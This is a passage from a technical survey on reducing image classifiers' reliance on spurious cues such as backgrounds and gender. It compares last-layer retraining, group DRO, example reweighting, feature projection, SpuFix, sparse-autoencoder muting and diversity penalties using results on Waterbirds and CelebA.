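| How often the colour matches the class | Standard training | DFR |
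|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

Up to 95%, a new last layer recovers almost everything. Beyond that, a gap of 14 to 17 points remains even with balanced data.

The backbone can still have a problem even when worst-group accuracy is good. If swapping the cue still changes the output noticeably after retraining, as it did on Chew and Wang's image pairs, the new layer probably relies on features that mix the cue with the core feature. It may then fail on images where the cue is stronger than it was in the test images.

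Retraining a few more layers on the same balanced images helps check whether the backbone's features are adequate. On Waterbirds, retraining the last two layers from scratch gave 93.1% accuracy, the same as retraining only the last one, and retraining the whole last block gave 90.7%. On CelebA, accuracy fell from 88.3% with only the last layer retrained to 87.2% with the last two and 83.0% with the whole last block. Those backbones already had the features the last layer needed. If retraining the extra layers does improve accuracy on new images, the features need to change.

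## Reweighting examples when group labels are scarce

Retraining the last layer on balanced data requires someone to label the cue in enough images to fill every group. When few or no such labels exist, the usual alternative is to keep the skewed data and change how much each image counts. Training then minimises

Σ_i a_i·ℓ_i

where ℓ_i is the loss on image i and a_i is the weight of that image. The methods differ mainly in where these example weights come from.

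### Weights from group labels

If every training image has a group label, the simplest choice is to weight each image by the inverse of its group's size. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Drawing from every group equally often has the same effect on average. Subsampling also balances the groups, but it keeps only 56 images from each, or 224 of the 4,795 training images.

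Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, adjusts the influence of each group during training. It looks for network weights θ that solve

min over θ, max over g, of (average loss in group g)

The algorithm gives each group a share q_g of the influence, with all shares equal at first, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random and draw an image from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q·ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that image and η_q is a small step size.
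3. Rescale the shares so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network with θ ← θ − η_θ·q_g·∇ℓ.

Groups gain influence when their loss is high. If two groups start with equal weight, and one's loss stays at 2 while the other's stays at 0.1, then after 100 draws from each with η_q = 0.01, the high-loss group has e^1.9 (about 6.7) times the weight of the other.

Group DRO only helps while some group still has a noticeable training loss. A large network can fit every training image, which leaves almost no loss to reduce in any group. On CelebA, fully trained group DRO networks had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as standard training. With a penalty on squared weights at least 1,000 times the usual strength, group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Standard training with the same penalties reached only 21.3% and 37.8%, because a network that can no longer fit every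 image misclassifies images from the smallest groups first.

Networks also generalise worse on small groups. In the strongly regularised Waterbirds network, accuracy on new images was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and 1.0 point below for the largest, landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size, before taking the maximum. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA.

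When tuned equally carefully, fixed weights did nearly as well as group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI, a text task in which negation words are the spurious cue, they scored 64.8%, below both standard training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex in θ, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO. For neural networks, such weights may not exist, and inverse group size is only a guess at what they would be.

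### Weights from a network's mistakes

When only a few images have group labels, one option is to predict the rest. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes such a method, Spread Spurious Attribute, which trains a model to recognise the groups and then runs group DRO using the predicted labels.

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) uses no group labels to compute its example weights:

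1. Train a network in the standard way for a limited number of passes.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a second network on data in which every image from the error set appears many times.

This works because a network relies heavily on the cue early in training, so it misclassifies many of the images whose cue conflicts with the label. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). They made up only 19.1% of the error set, so the set held about 257 images.

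Some of the other images in the error set were waterbirds on water, where the cue agrees with the label. These also helped because waterbirds are the rarer class, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group made almost no difference (86%). The mix of groups therefore matters much more than which images the network misclassified.

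JTT isn't well suited to repairing a finished classifier, because it trains a whole new network. A finished classifier also usually gets all its training images right, which leaves no mistakes to form the error set. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first network had trained for 40 to 60 passes, and worse outside that range.

### Automatic Feature Reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, avoid both problems by looking for mistakes on held-out images and retraining only the last layer. They train the network on 80% of the training set. For each image i in the other 20%, they record p_i, the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and set

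a_i ∝ β_y·exp(−γ·p_i)

Here β_y is 1 divided by the number of held-out images in the class, and γ controls how strongly poor predictions count. With γ = 4.4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 50 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.99. The new last layer v then minimises

Σ_i a_i·ℓ_i + λ‖v − v₀‖²

where v₀ is the old last layer. The second term is the L2-SP penalty applied to the last layer, so a large λ would also preserve the old weight on the cue.

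On Waterbirds, γ = 4.4 gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is close to balanced. On CelebA, no value of γ came close to balancing the groups. The network also does worse on blond women than on people who aren't blond, and blond women outnumber blond men by about 16 to 1. Raising the weight of badly predicted images therefore gives blond women too much weight before blond men have enough.

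A better formula for the weights would not solve this. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the most balanced weights it could from the predictions and class labels, and this also failed on CelebA. With weights computed from the true groups, the same procedure reached 86%, compared with 82.0% for Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR).

### Retraining with class labels only

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) retrained the last layer without group labels, using held-out images drawn equally often from each class. Worst-group accuracy was 92.6% on Waterbirds and 73.7% on CelebA. Balancing the groups instead gave 92.4% and 87.0%, respectively.

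The Waterbirds result is less impressive because the held-out images came from the validation set, where backgrounds are balanced, an advantage CelebA doesn't have. Retraining on CelebA without balancing the classes gave only 41.9%, so class balance accounts for much of the improvement, but not all of it.

A few minority-group images can provide much of the benefit of a balanced set. LaBonte and colleagues started from balanced sets and replaced some of the worst-group images with other images of the same class. On CelebA, for example, they went from 92 images in every group to 23 blond men and 161 blond women. Across four datasets, a quarter of the worst-group images gave 67% of the full improvement on average.

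They also reported a "free lunch". Training on 95% of the data and then retraining the last layer on the other 5%, with balanced classes in both stages, scored up to 17 points higher than class-balanced training on all the data. Hill and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on this, since equally skewed held-out data brought no clear gain.

LaBonte and colleagues proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) to get closer to group balance. SELF compares the finished network with a checkpoint from early in its training and picks the held-out images on which their predictions differ most. Only these images, which can number as few as 20, need class labels. SELF then fine-tunes the existing last layer on them. On CelebA, it reached 83.9%, though randomly chosen images did surprisingly well (80.2%, with a spread of 6.4 points between runs).

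The table compares worst-group accuracies, most of them collected in *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The results in every row except ProME's date from 2019 to 2023.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Last layer retrained with balanced classes | none | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| JTT | choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
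| AFR | choosing settings | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| SELF | choosing settings | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | predicting groups, choosing settings | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO | every training image, choosing settings | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| ProME | fitting the last layer, choosing settings | 93.1% | 89.3% |

ProME splits the training images by how clearly the network assigns them to their labelled class, and penalises differences in loss between the two halves. It then fits a balanced last layer to several checkpoints and keeps the best. On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer reduced the difference between four variants of the first stage from 12.2 points to 1.25. The choice of reweighting method before that step therefore seems to matter little on this dataset if balanced data for the last layer are available. Wang and colleagues also list XRM, which infers the groups without any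 group labels and then runs group DRO. It reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA.

### Why weights can lose their effect

Example weights can stop mattering when a classifier can fit all of its training data. An example with three images shows this. The score is again a weighted sum of a core input and a cue, but it now also includes a private detail that appears in only one photograph, such as an oddly shaped branch.

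| Training image | Label y | Core | Cue | Private detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | +1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The data are separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every image right. In that case, logistic regression trained for long enough by gradient descent approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which solves

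minimise w_c² + w_s² + w_p², subject to y·score ≥ 1 for every image

The example weights do not appear in this problem. Its solution is w_c = w_s = w_p = 1/3, which gives all three images a margin of 1. A new waterbird on land doesn't have the private detail, so its margin is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and the classifier gets it wrong. The classifier has memorised the training waterbird on land and still relies on the cue.

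Suppose the waterbird on land has an example weight of a and the other two images have a weight of 1. Once the waterbird image has a large margin m, its influence on the classifier's updates is about a·e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − log a)). A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by log 100, or about 4.6. With further training, that image gains an extra margin of about 4.6, and all the margins still grow without limit.

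If M is the margin of the two ordinary images, the margin of a new waterbird on land late in training is about

−M/3 + log(1.5·a)/6

With a = 100, this is positive until M reaches about 2.5 and negative after that. Keeping it positive until M = 10 would require a weight of about 300 million. With a = 1, a classifier that starts from zero misclassifies the new image from the first step.

Early stopping restores the effect of the example weights by ending training while M is still small. A strong penalty on the classifier's weights does the same by keeping the margins from growing, which fits the results of Sagawa and colleagues.

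Another remedy is to require different margins for different groups. If the waterbird on land must have a margin of 4 instead of 1, the solution becomes w_c = 0.58, w_s = 0.21 and w_p = 0.96, and a new waterbird on land has a margin of about +0.17. This requirement is part of the maximum-margin problem, so longer training doesn't cancel its effect.

Subsampling can also help because removing an image removes the condition it imposes. This makes no difference in the example, where the two ordinary images impose the same condition. But suppose the images of a large class lie at 0, 1 and 3 on some feature, and the only image of a small class lies at 5. The maximum-margin boundary is at 4. Removing the image at 3 moves the boundary to 3, which leaves more room for the small class. A large class is more likely to contain such extreme images, and random subsampling tends to remove them.

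### Choosing weights for a small retraining set

Weights in inverse proportion to class size work well with unlimited data but have no effect when the data are separable. Last-layer retraining often falls between these two extremes. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) worked out the best weight for this middle case with two classes of unequal size.

Let δ = d/n be the number of features divided by the number of retraining images, and let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the smaller and larger class. For features with a normal distribution and the squared loss, both classes have the same error if each image of the smaller class has the weight

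ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1)·δ/(2π₊ − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second is a correction that grows as data become scarce. If the smaller class makes up 20% of the data and there are five images per feature (δ = 0.2), the usual weight is 4 but the formula gives 7. The formula holds only for δ below 2π₊, which is 0.4 here. Above that limit, the smaller class has the higher error whatever its weight.

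Under these assumptions, weighting also beats subsampling, because subsampling discards data. When the classes' average features are 4 standard deviations apart, the formulas of Stromberg and colleagues give an error of 5.5% for weighting in this example and 9.1% for subsampling. The gap closes as the amount of data grows.

Real features are highly redundant, so setting d to the total number of features would be misleading. Stromberg and colleagues instead set d to the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the features' variance, which was only 3 for a CelebA task (straight hair) and 2 for telling planes from trucks in CIFAR-10. With 20 retraining images, of which 9% were planes, the formula raises the weight from about 10 to about 21, and the higher weight gave more balanced results. With 90 images, the formula gives about 11, so the correction matters mainly for very small sets.

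They acknowledge that counting directions this way is a rule of thumb, and in their experiments they weighted classes rather than groups defined by a cue. The formula is a reasonable starting point for a search, but it doesn't replace testing on the minority groups.

### Class balancing and the spread of features

Even balancing the classes can lower worst-group accuracy. In *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, a master's thesis at Georgia Tech, Zhang (2025) compared three ways to balance classes on two image and two text datasets. Two of them, repeating examples from the smaller class and giving those examples more weight, often made worst-group accuracy collapse when the classes were very unequal. A likely reason is that the model memorised those examples.

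Discarding images of the larger class avoids this but can remove much of that class's minority group. In Waterbirds, cutting the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds would leave only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Zhang's mixture balancing discards some images of the larger class and resamples the rest, and it consistently improved worst-group accuracy.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) also found that the effects of class balancing and model size depend on the details. A larger network alone therefore does not reliably improve group robustness.

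Both works point out that, even after balancing, the features of the minority group within each class vary more along their main directions than those of the majority group, meaning that their covariance matrix has larger top eigenvalues. If the margins in two groups are normally distributed with a mean of 2 but have standard deviations of 1 and 2, about 2% of the images in the less variable group are on the wrong side of the boundary, compared with 16% in the other. This might explain some of the remaining errors in minority groups, though neither work establishes it as the cause.

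### Reweighting CLIP

CLIP still needs these repairs despite its pretraining on web images and captions. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues) compared them on two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image backbone and one with a vision transformer (ViT). The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT, Waterbirds | ViT, CelebA |
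|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 45.6% | 52.8% | 57.9% | 23.3% |
| AFR | 48.4% | 53.4% | 73.4% | 70.0% |
| JTT | 61.7% | 60.2% | 83.6% | 75.6% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 73.2% | 82.2% | 89.7% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | 75.1% | 84.1% | 90.8% | 88.3% |

With group labels, retraining the last layer did nearly as well as group DRO, so CLIP's features contain much of the necessary information about birds and hair. Without group labels, AFR barely improved CLIP ResNet-50. AFR's example weights are the likely problem, because a balanced last layer did about 25 to 29 points better than AFR on the same backbone.

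You et al. ran this comparison to promote their own method, so they may not have tuned AFR and JTT as carefully as their inventors would have. Their method trains CLIP's final projection to move misclassified images towards the centre of their class. It reached 76.9% on Waterbirds with the ResNet-50 and 88.2% with the ViT, without using group labels for training.

### Signs that reweighting is failing

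A method that gives more weight to misclassified images does so whether the cause is a misleading background or a wrong label. If 1% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, that would be 48 images, almost as many as the 56 waterbirds on land. Waterbirds is known to contain some wrong labels, so it is worth checking the most heavily weighted images before training on them.

Very low accuracy on the chosen examples after retraining is another warning sign. When LaBonte and colleagues tested a version of SELF that chooses the examples with the highest loss, its accuracy on those examples fell as low as 0% on MultiNLI. Choosing examples by disagreement worked much better on a dataset of toxic comments (79.1% against 62.7%), though not on MultiNLI.

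The network may also have memorised a small minority group, in which case giving its images more weight adds little. Wang and colleagues fitted balanced last layers to the same backbones using either training or validation images. On Waterbirds, where the smallest training group has 56 images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 images, the difference was under 2 points. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, using training images lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by less than 3 points, so the size of the drop varies between networks. A large gap between training and test accuracy in the smallest group suggests memorisation.

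*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) deals with memorisation by training the features and the last layer on separate parts of the training set. AFR does the same, but this leaves few minority images for the last layer. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set is 959 images, of which only about 11 show waterbirds on land. Qiu and colleagues measure the loss of information by the effective sample size, 1/Σa_i², where the example weights a_i sum to 1. If the four groups have equal total weight, the 959 images have an effective sample size of only about 130.

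Reweighting can also lose its benefit when there are no group labels for choosing the settings. Choosing them by average validation accuracy lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, which is worse than standard training on both datasets (see the earlier table).

Choosing hyperparameters takes far fewer group labels than fitting the last layer. On Waterbirds, JTT kept its accuracy with 119 group-labelled validation images but fell to 76.0% with half as many. AFR achieved almost its full improvement on Waterbirds with only five such images, while a last layer fitted directly to those five did worse than standard training. On CelebA, fitting the last layer directly worked better than using the labels to choose hyperparameters once enough labels were available.

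## Changing the features when the last layer is not enough

A last layer can only reweight the features that the backbone produces. If no set of weights can separate the bird from the lake in those features, or if someone will later fit a new last layer to skewed data, the features themselves have to change. The most direct way to change them is to delete the part of the feature vector that encodes the spurious cue.

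### Projecting out a cue direction

Suppose the cue shifts the feature vector along a direction v, scaled to length 1. Multiplying every feature vector by

P = I − vvᵀ

removes its component along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

The mixed features f₁ = x_c + 3·x_s and f₂ = x_c + x_s, used earlier to explain last-layer retraining, also illustrate this projection. The cue moves these features along (3, 1), and the core feature moves them along (1, 1). Scaling (3, 1) to length 1 gives v ≈ (0.95, 0.32), so P has the rows (0.1, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.9). P maps (3, 1) to (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (−0.2, 0.6), so the projected features are −0.2·x_c and 0.6·x_c, which no longer depend on the cue. If both features have a weight of 0.5, the score changes from x_c + 2·x_s, which misclassifies every conflicting image, to 0.2·x_c, which classifies every image correctly.

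However, the projection also removes part of the core signal. It shortens the vector (1, 1) from a length of 1.41 to 0.63. The fraction of the core signal that remains is √(1 − cos²), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the core and cue directions. In the table, the core feature shifts the features by 1 in either direction, and random noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

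| Cosine between core and cue | Core signal left | Best accuracy after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 95% |
| 0.89 (the example above) | 45% | 81% |
| 0.96 | 28% | 71% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

The old last layer may also stop working. With weights of 1 and 0, the score in the example changes from x_c + 3·x_s to −0.2·x_c, which is wrong for every image. Retraining the layers after the projection is therefore safer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* adds that the layers before the projection must stay frozen, because otherwise training can move the cue to a new direction.

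Finding v requires images with cue labels, and they should come from a single class. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 2% of the birds on land. The difference between the average water image and the average land image therefore includes much of the difference between waterbirds and landbirds. With x_c and x_s as the two features, the difference between the averages is 2 along the cue and 1.67 along the core feature. Comparing waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land avoids this problem, but the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land.

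### SpuFix

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and no cue labels. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, let the classifier propose candidate cues and asked people to judge them. Their repair, SpuFix, works on one class at a time:

1. Multiply each feature by its weight in the score for the class. Apart from a constant, these products add up to the score.
2. Run a principal component analysis on the products over the training images of the class. This finds the directions in which they vary most.
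3. Rewrite the score as a constant plus one contribution α_l from each component l.
4. Have a person mark the components that respond to something other than the object.
5. Subtract the marked components' positive contributions from the score:

new score = old score − Σ max(α_l, 0)

One component for "hummingbird" responds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of that class's training images. Photographs of feeders without birds led four ImageNet classifiers to predict "hummingbird". Graffiti had the same effect for "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves did for "koala".

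The human work took about 13 hours, or 45 seconds per class. For each of ten components, the labeller saw the five training images with the highest contributions and an artificial image made by altering a plain grey one to increase the component's contribution. After a second person checked the results, 322 components in 233 classes remained. The artificial images are recognisable only if the network was adversarially trained, so Neuhaus and colleagues found the components in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. To repair another classifier, they look for the direction in that classifier's weighted features that varies most closely with α_l over the same training images.

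The test of SpuFix used 75 photographs for each of 100 components, all showing the cue without the object. The score in the table is the probability that a classifier rates a real picture of the class above one of these photographs. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Classifier | Score before | Score after | ImageNet accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% and 56.8% |
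| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% and 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% and 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% and 87.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.912 | 0.914 | 88.2% and 88.2% |

The first row probably overstates the method's benefit, because Neuhaus and colleagues selected the photographs using the same components that SpuFix then removes from that network. The other gains are small. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, helped ConvNeXt-L far more than SpuFix did. Bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes in that collection, so a network is trained to tell them apart from hummingbirds and koalas.

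For an ImageNet classifier, SpuFix costs almost nothing, since the marked components already exist. Someone with different classes would have to repeat the labelling.

### Muting units of a sparse autoencoder

Le and colleagues found single features that respond to a skin lesion in one image and to a coloured patch in another. Setting such a feature to zero would remove both. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, first try to separate the two. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the feature vector as a longer list of units, most of them inactive for any given image, and then reconstructs the original vector from them. Its training loss for a feature vector x, with reconstruction x̂ and unit activations h_j, is

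‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ_j |h_j|

The second term keeps most units at zero. The hope is that patches and lesions then activate different units.

The repair runs a small set of cue-labelled images through the autoencoder and correlates each unit's activation with the presence of the cue. It then sets the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, reconstructs the features, and passes them to the original last layer. The classifier's own weights don't change.

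The table compares worst-group accuracy after muting with that of Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), using 25 or 200 labelled images per group.

| Network and data | Before | Muting, 25 | DFR, 25 | Muting, 200 | DFR, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |
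| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

Muting has a clear advantage on the skin images when labels are scarce and the network is a ResNet-50. It only has to rank the units, while DFR must fit a weight for each of 2,048 features. The 5-point lead on Waterbirds is less certain because the test sets had 100 images per group, which gives a standard error of about 4 points.

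The results were mixed on AlexNet, an older and weaker network. With 200 images per group, training on groups of equal size reached 72.1% on Waterbirds, about 22 points more than muting.

Muting also worked with labels from only one class. Using 25 images of one class that contained the cue and 25 that didn't, it reached 81.8% on Waterbirds and 74.3% on the skin images with the ResNet-50. Muting is therefore a good candidate when one of the minority groups is nearly impossible to find.

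Accuracy also stayed about the same until Ahsan and colleagues had muted more than 70% of the units. They take this as a sign that the autoencoder separates the cue from the core features well, but it could also mean that most units have little effect on the output.

### What a new last layer learns from a repaired backbone

A classifier can have high worst-group accuracy even if its backbone still makes the cue easy to use. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) demonstrated this on CelebA in *BiasFlow*. They froze ResNet-18 backbones trained with different methods and replaced the last layers with new ones fitted to the original skewed training data. They also trained linear probes to predict gender from the features.

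| Training of the backbone | Worst group, own last layer | Worst group, new last layer from skewed data | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.9% | 40.0% | 93.2% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% |
| Standard training with centroid penalty | 54.6% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
| Group DRO with centroid penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 72.2% |

With a new last layer, group DRO's backbone was hardly better than the standard one. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that nearly all of group DRO's advantage lies in the last layer. Deng and colleagues point out that the result doesn't show that the original group DRO classifier relies on gender. Someone who uses that classifier unchanged may have nothing to fix. The backbone becomes a problem when it is reused for further training on skewed data.

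The centroid penalty in the last two rows compares averages within each class:

penalty = (1/C)·Σ_c ‖μ(c, cue) − μ(c, no cue)‖² / d

Here C is the number of classes, d is the number of features, and μ is the average feature vector of a group. This is close to the invariance term in connectivity-based fine-tuning. It requires a cue label for every training image, as group DRO does, so the fairest test is to add it to group DRO. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 87.5% on UrbanCars, but by only about 1 point on Waterbirds.

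Matching the averages doesn't remove the cue. If half the men have a feature value of −1 and half have +1, while all the women have 0, the averages are equal but the feature still reveals gender. Even with the penalty, the probe identified gender 72% of the time from group DRO's features.

The benefit also mostly disappeared when the whole network continued training. After 30 more passes of standard training on the skewed data, worst-group accuracy fell to 42.6% for group DRO and to 44.4% for group DRO with the penalty. A network repaired with DFR kept more of its accuracy if its backbone had been trained with the penalty (63.5% against 43.7%), although the results varied by about 13 points between runs. The penalty can also damage related features. A probe for lipstick lost about 21 points on the group DRO backbone, which would matter for reusing that backbone in tasks involving make-up.

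Deng and colleagues also tried constraining the direction between the two classes' averages to be orthogonal to the direction between the two genders' averages. In a single run with standard training, this barely changed worst-group accuracy (37.8%, compared with 38.3% without a constraint), while the centroid penalty raised it to 61.1%. Even when the two directions are orthogonal, gender differences can remain within each class, and a last layer trained on skewed data can still use them.

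Pruning changes a backbone by deleting weights. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park and colleagues, 2023) searches a biased network for a smaller subnetwork that relies on the core feature. The method needs no group labels. It first uses a deliberately biased network to identify images that seem to conflict with the cue, much as Just Train Twice does, then counts those images more heavily in the search. A contrastive term also pulls together the features of images that share a class but differ in the cue. Park and colleagues report better results than earlier debiasing methods, with far fewer weights. They also warn that when conflicting images are very rare, an ordinary search tends to keep the weights that detect the cue.

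### Classifiers that have to behave differently

Another approach is to train several classifiers on the same skewed data and force them to use different features. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, do this by comparing input gradients. A classifier's input gradient shows how much its highest class score changes when each input feature changes slightly. For classifiers g_i and g_j and training examples h_k, the loss includes

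λ·Σ_{i≠j} Σ_k ∇g_i(h_k)·∇g_j(h_k)

which is large when two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way.

This is a stronger demand than a difference in weights. In the earlier example with four hidden neurons, moving the computation to the two unused neurons made the new weights orthogonal to the old ones without changing the function. The input gradient is (0.5, 5) in both cases, and the inner product of the two gradients is 25.25, so the penalty would be high. To lower it, one of the classifiers has to respond differently to its inputs. Near a training example h_k, a classifier's score is approximately

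g(h) ≈ g(h_k) + (h − h_k)·∇g(h_k)

so classifiers that agree on the training data but have different gradients start to disagree as the inputs move away from it.

Duplicate features are still a loophole, except under Yunis's representation-similarity penalty. Two classifiers that use different copies of the cue can have orthogonal gradients and still give every real image the same score.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label. They trained 32 small networks at a time, then randomised all but one picture to see whether any network could use the remaining one. The table shows the best of the 32 networks on each test.

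| Training | Digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Networks with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Only this picture predicts the label | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All the independent networks used only the digits. With the penalty, some networks learned to use each of the other pictures, though not as well as networks that had no alternative.

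The gains on natural photographs were smaller. In one dataset, the task is to identify the activity in a picture, such as climbing, and the test images show the activities in unfamiliar places. The best of 64 classifiers improved from 64.9% to 67.1%. Penalising the size of each classifier's gradient, without comparing classifiers, gave 67.0%, so the forced diversity may not have caused the improvement.

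### Choosing among the classifiers

The penalty produces different classifiers but doesn't show which one is right. As Teney and colleagues note, the activity dataset could equally well be a dataset for recognising places, because both explanations fit the training labels. A validation set with the same skew can't identify the right classifier either. Choosing one requires extra information, such as images in which the cue conflicts with the label, counterfactual tests, or an expert's inspection of the features each classifier uses. The method therefore still requires some knowledge of the cue, but only after training.

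The best-of-64 accuracies come from choosing the winner on the test set, so they show what a perfect choice would achieve. A small selection set would make the choice less reliable. If 64 classifiers all had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the luckiest would score about 89% on 100 images. To check that their choice was more than luck, Teney and colleagues took the best classifier from a test on art paintings and used it to detect horses and people in a different collection of photographs. It scored 79.7, compared with 74.6 for the best of the independently trained classifiers. (The measure is the area under the ROC curve, scaled so that 100 is perfect.)

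Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, combine the different features instead of choosing one classifier. They keep a pretrained backbone frozen and work in two stages:

1. On the large skewed dataset, find the direction in the features that best predicts the label. Then find the best direction orthogonal to the first, then the best one orthogonal to both, and so on up to d directions.
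2. On a small labelled set that represents the intended use, fit a linear classifier to the d values that these directions give for each image.

Orthogonality prevents redundancy among the directions. If the second direction captures another version of the background, it takes up one of the d places, but the method can still work because the second stage can give that direction a weight of zero.

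Keeping fewer directions makes the second stage easier to fit. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the extra error that consists, up to constants and a small additional term, of

‖(I − Π_d)·w*‖ + √(d/M)

where w* is the best linear classifier for the intended use, Π_d is the projection onto the d directions, and M is the number of images in the small set. The first term measures how much of w* the chosen directions miss. With 64 images, the second term is 4 for 1,024 features but only 0.5 for 16 directions.

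In the experiments, this improved accuracy by 5% to 15% over fitting a last layer to all the features when target data were limited. For example, accuracy on a set of satellite images rose from 17.5% to 20.2% with one labelled image per class, and from 35.1% to 37.2% with five. A single direction often worked best when the new images resembled the training set, while minority groups in Waterbirds and CelebA required more directions. This makes sense if the first directions contain mostly the cue.

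The small set determines which features the classifier uses, so its composition matters. If it contained only waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, a classifier could fit it perfectly by predicting "waterbird" for every land background and "landbird" for every water background. The experiments also used a separate labelled validation set to choose d and other settings, so the method needs more labels than those in the small set.

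### An adapter that avoids a labelled attribute

Labels can also determine which direction an orthogonality constraint blocks. In *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, Kamalaruban, Anderson and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who isn't allowed to see people's gender and a compliance officer who has that information. The officer trains a LoRA adapter (the thin matrices A and B) to predict gender from faces, and shares only the adapter. The developer then trains a second adapter for the actual task, penalizing overlap with the first. GRASP also blocks a direction during training, but finds it without labels.

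In each layer, the overlap between the two adapters' A matrices is the product A_taskᵀ·A_gender, which is zero when they are orthogonal. The same applies to the B matrices. (The printed penalty is smallest when this product equals the identity matrix, which would reward alignment. This is probably a misprint, but if the experiments used that formula, their results don't concern orthogonal adapters.)

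They compared the method with plain fine-tuning and two other repairs. One subtracts the gender adapter from the network before training on the task. The other, a different kind of adversarial training from the one described earlier, is meant to make gender hard to predict from the features. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two classes.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Subtraction | Adversarial | Orthogonality |
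|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 years old | 89.5% | 88.8% | 86.6% | 89.8% |
| Bald | 96.2% | 95.6% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Smiling | 93.0% | 92.8% | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| Wearing a hat | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% | 98.8% |

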